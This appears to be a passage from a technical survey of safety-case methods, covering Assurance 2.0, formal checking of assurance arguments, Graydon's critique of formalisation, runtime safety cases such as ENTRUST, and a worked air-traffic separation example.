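*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for every reasoning step in a safety case to be deductive, even when the claims are in English, so that doubts remain only about the evidence and the claims it directly supports.

Suppose an author claims that a testing process is sound, with subclaims that the testers judge results correctly, that the procedure is sound, and that they tested the actual software. The step from these subclaims to the main claim is not deductive, because the process could be flawed in some other way. The author has to add a "side claim" that these are the only threats to the process, and support it with something like a hazard analysis. During development, a tool could insert an unsupported side claim that something is missing, as a reminder.

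Adding the premise that engineers have identified every hazard makes the argument over hazards deductive. Graydon objects in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that this only moves the doubt to the premise, since nobody can be certain that it is true. The objection is correct, but much of the reason for adding the premise is to make that doubt explicit.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask authors to consider how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. One measure of this compares the probability of the evidence e when the claim c is true with its probability when c is false:

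(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, a result near 0 means it is weak, and a negative result means it counts against the claim.

A safety case might claim that crews begin to turn within six seconds in ordinary flight, and cite as evidence that crews did so in a simulator. If the claim is true, the chance of this result might be 95%. But crews in a trial expect an instruction, so the chance might be 80% even if the claim is false. The measure is then 0.15 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.09. For timings from ordinary flights, the chances might be 95% and 5%, which give 0.90. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough answers such as "low" or "high". They want authors to ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

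Deductive steps also make it possible to put an upper limit on doubt about a conclusion. If eight claims each have a 1% chance of being false, a conclusion that follows from them has at most an 8% chance of being false, even if the doubts are related. This limit helps in large cases only if the evidence is very strong. With 100 claims, each would need a 99.99% chance of being true to guarantee at least a 99% chance for the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding up the doubts for steps that are not deductive, but that sum can be too low because the step itself may fail.

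To counter confirmation bias, a separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. The countercase needs only one strong objection to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems. It treats a case as incomplete until the team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If a defeater holds up, developers may have to change the AI system, or take it offline if it is already in use.

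### Checking the argument by machine

Brunel and Cazin (2012), in *Formal Verification of a Safety Argumentation and Application to a Complex UAV System*, formalise the argument itself. Their example is a drone that shares the sky with other aircraft, and the system includes air traffic management as well as the drone's controls. They seem to start with a KAOS goal structure and translate its claims into temporal logic, so that software can check whether the argument is correct. According to Graydon, the claim that the drone's detect-and-avoid function is correct becomes:

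□(d < dmin → ((d ≠ 0) U (d > dmin)))

Here d is the distance to an obstacle. Whenever the obstacle is closer than the minimum distance, d must stay above zero until it exceeds the minimum again. (As Graydon prints the formula, □ applies only to d < dmin. That version would be true of any drone that was ever clear of the obstacle, so the brackets here must be what Brunel and Cazin intended.)

The formula allows a drone to pass one metre from an airliner, which few people would call correct avoidance. A computer can prove that lower-level goals imply the formula, but it cannot check whether the formula is strict enough, so a person has to notice that it is too weak.

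Murphy and colleagues' 2025 paper defines more generally what makes a GSN-like case correct. Subgoals g1 to gn soundly refine a goal g when:

(g1 ∧ … ∧ gn) ⇒ g

This is KAOS's completeness condition, except that the author must write any domain properties as subgoals. A case is "supported" when every step is a sound refinement and every piece of evidence is adequate for its goal. Murphy and colleagues prove that the top goal of a supported case is true. But they assume that somebody can always decide whether evidence is adequate, and reviewers spend most of their time on that question.

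They also prove that certain templates are valid, so authors don't have to prove each use from scratch. One template splits a claim about a set S into claims about smaller sets X1 to Xn. An author might split all conflicts in Sector A by aircraft type, for example. The argument is sound if the smaller sets together cover the whole:

S ⊆ X1 ∪ … ∪ Xn

This condition fails if drones enter the sector but the list of types omits them. *PLACIDUS* prints the condition backwards, with the smaller sets inside S. A list with gaps would satisfy that version, even though the condition is meant to prevent such gaps.

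The proof of the model-checking template is also short. If the tool is sound and reports success, every behaviour of the model satisfies the formula. If the formula is right, every behaviour that satisfies it also satisfies the original claim. So every behaviour of the model satisfies the claim.

Murphy and colleagues developed these methods for families of products. A device with twenty optional features can have more than a million versions, too many for engineers to write a separate safety case for each. The researchers therefore build one case for the whole family, and their tool identifies which parts may need revision when the design changes. They demonstrated this on a line of medical devices.

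### Several formal tools in one case

NASA researchers and academic colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), a study of an autonomous inspection rover. They wrote requirements for the rover's parts in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with an exact meaning. A FRETISH requirement might read, "Whenever reading <= 10000 the alerter shall at the next timepoint satisfy alert." A tool can translate such a sentence into temporal logic, so engineers don't have to write the formula themselves.

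*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* describes a study that used two kinds of verification. The researchers translated diagrams of the rover's control software into Lustre, a language suited to automatic checking, and they also used refinement proofs in Event-B. They used AdvoCATE to combine the results in a single assurance case.

The study shows that one safety case can combine results from quite different formal tools. The case is needed because no single tool checked everything. Using several tools adds work, though, because each has its own model and the case must support the claim that the models describe the same rover. Otherwise, two correct proofs might be about slightly different machines.

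### Does formalising the argument help?

In 2015, Graydon reviewed 20 papers that proposed formalising all or part of an assurance argument. None offered substantial evidence that formalisation would help, or even that it would solve a real problem with safety cases. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

Graydon's main objection concerns the kind of mistake that a computer can find. A proof checker detects errors of form, such as using a conclusion as its own premise. It cannot detect an error of meaning. Graydon shows this with a program that accepts the following argument:

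- Banks are next to rivers.
- Desert Bank is a bank.
- So Desert Bank is next to a river.

The program does not detect that "bank" has two meanings. Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of fallacy in three real safety cases, and none was strictly an error of form.

Supporters could reply that writing an argument in logic forces the author to state missing premises. Graydon answers that an author can just as easily state a false premise, for example that a program meets its deadlines if it has passed a code review and its unit tests. The computer would accept this premise, so a person would still have to catch the error.

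Many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors cannot read formal notation. If they misunderstand the argument and make more mistakes than the checker prevents, formalisation could make the system less safe. Graydon suggests experiments to find out. One would ask some reviewers to look for all kinds of fallacy and others to leave errors of form to a computer, and compare how long they take and what they miss. Another would test how well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument.

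More tools have appeared since then. Chen and colleagues' tool uses counterexamples to explain what is wrong with an argument, and they tried it on automated guided vehicles, among other systems. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes automatic analysis of Assurance 2.0 cases. Bloomfield and Rushby planned to evaluate their method along the lines Graydon suggested, but nobody seems to have published the comparison he asked for, with formal and informal arguments reviewed side by side.

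His objection is weak against proof used as evidence, since he accepts that engineers can prove that code refines a specification. It is more serious for outer arguments, because Haley and colleagues never explain why these have to be formal. A careful reader might also have noticed, without a formal argument, that the first HR design had no way to recognise HR staff. Assurance 2.0 keeps to English, which avoids most of the difficulty for readers, but its benefits are also unmeasured. The objection is strongest against formalising the whole argument. AI has made proofs much easier to write, which weakens the complaint about effort, but it does not help an assessor who cannot tell whether a formula is right.

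### Safety cases that change while the system runs

Some software changes its own settings in use, so its developers cannot finish the safety case in advance. Calinescu and colleagues propose a method for such systems called ENTRUST, which they try on an underwater vehicle that collects data about the ocean. It has four main steps:

1. Before the mission, engineers verify the controller, which is the software that chooses the vehicle's settings.
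2. They write the parts of the safety case that will not change, and leave places for evidence about the current settings.
3. During the mission, when a sensor slows down or fails, the controller uses a model to find settings that still meet the requirements.
4. It adopts these settings and adds the new results to the safety case, which is then complete again.

The vehicle has to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 m, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Suppose it has two sensors that each take four measurements a second, that each measurement uses three joules, and that 90% of measurements are accurate enough. At 3 m/s, the vehicle covers 10 m in about 3.3 seconds, takes 24 sufficiently accurate measurements and uses 80 joules.

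If one sensor then drops to one measurement a second, the vehicle gets only 15 good measurements at that speed. At 2 m/s, it has five seconds for each 10 m, which gives 22.5 good measurements on average and uses 75 joules. The controller can therefore slow down and record the calculation as evidence. (These sensor figures are invented. ENTRUST uses a probabilistic model, and accuracy may also depend on speed.)

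If the controller finds no suitable settings within two seconds, it must stop the vehicle. Nobody can review new evidence in that time, so reviewers have to approve the models and the form of the argument beforehand. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are right and that the rest of the vehicle works correctly, so engineers need an ordinary safety case to support those assumptions.

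### Dividing the two-aircraft case

If the two-aircraft proof is sound, separation cannot fail more often than the premises do. The proof can therefore help show that Sector A meets its agreed rate.

Once the engineers declare conflicts at 10,250 m, six premises need support. If each of the six fails in no more than two conflicts per million, the aircraft lose separation in no more than 12 per million. This bound may be too cautious, because a fast crew can make up for a slow controller.

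The proof also strengthens the claim that the hazard log lists every credible cause, because the six premises cover every way to lose separation within the model. The engineers still have to argue that the model, which contains only two aircraft, is adequate.

| Claim | Before service | In service |
|---|---|---|
| The premises keep two aircraft 1,000 m apart. | Prove it, and have a computer check the proof. | Investigate any loss of separation in which every premise seems to have held. |
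| The program shows an alert straight after a radar reading of 10,250 m or less. | Prove that the code does this, and argue that the model of the computer is right. | Record late and missing alerts. |
| A third aircraft never forces a crew to turn back. | Model-check groups of up to four aircraft, and argue that larger groups are rare enough. | Count the aircraft in each conflict. |
| Radar readings are at most five seconds late. | Argue from tests, including some in heavy rain. | Compare radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast. |
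| Controllers and crews respond within ten seconds. | Argue from simulator trials and ordinary flights. | Time every response. |
| Turns take effect within 20 seconds, and crews do not turn back early. | Argue from flight trials, procedures and incident records. | Track aircraft after each turn. |
| Aircraft close at no more than 250 m/s. | Argue from the types allowed in the sector. | Measure speeds without relying on the same radar. |
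| Aircraft are more than 10,250 m apart when they first appear. | Argue from the departure procedure. | Record the distance at first contact. |
| A separation of 1,000 m is enough. | Argue from wake turbulence, position errors and past accidents. | Review near misses. |

Each monitor needs an owner with the authority to act. An underwater vehicle can stop when its safety case fails, but an aircraft cannot, so the sector's managers have to decide in advance how to respond. They might admit fewer aircraft or widen the distance at which the program declares a conflict.

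Suppose the records show that some crews now take 12 seconds to begin a turn instead of six. The whole sequence could then last 42 seconds, and the aircraft might get 10,500 m closer in that time. The engineers would have to declare conflicts at 11,750 m, including the 250 m margin for the one-second steps. The same proof works with the new numbers. But controllers would see more alerts, so the engineers would have to argue again that controllers can respond to each one within four seconds.
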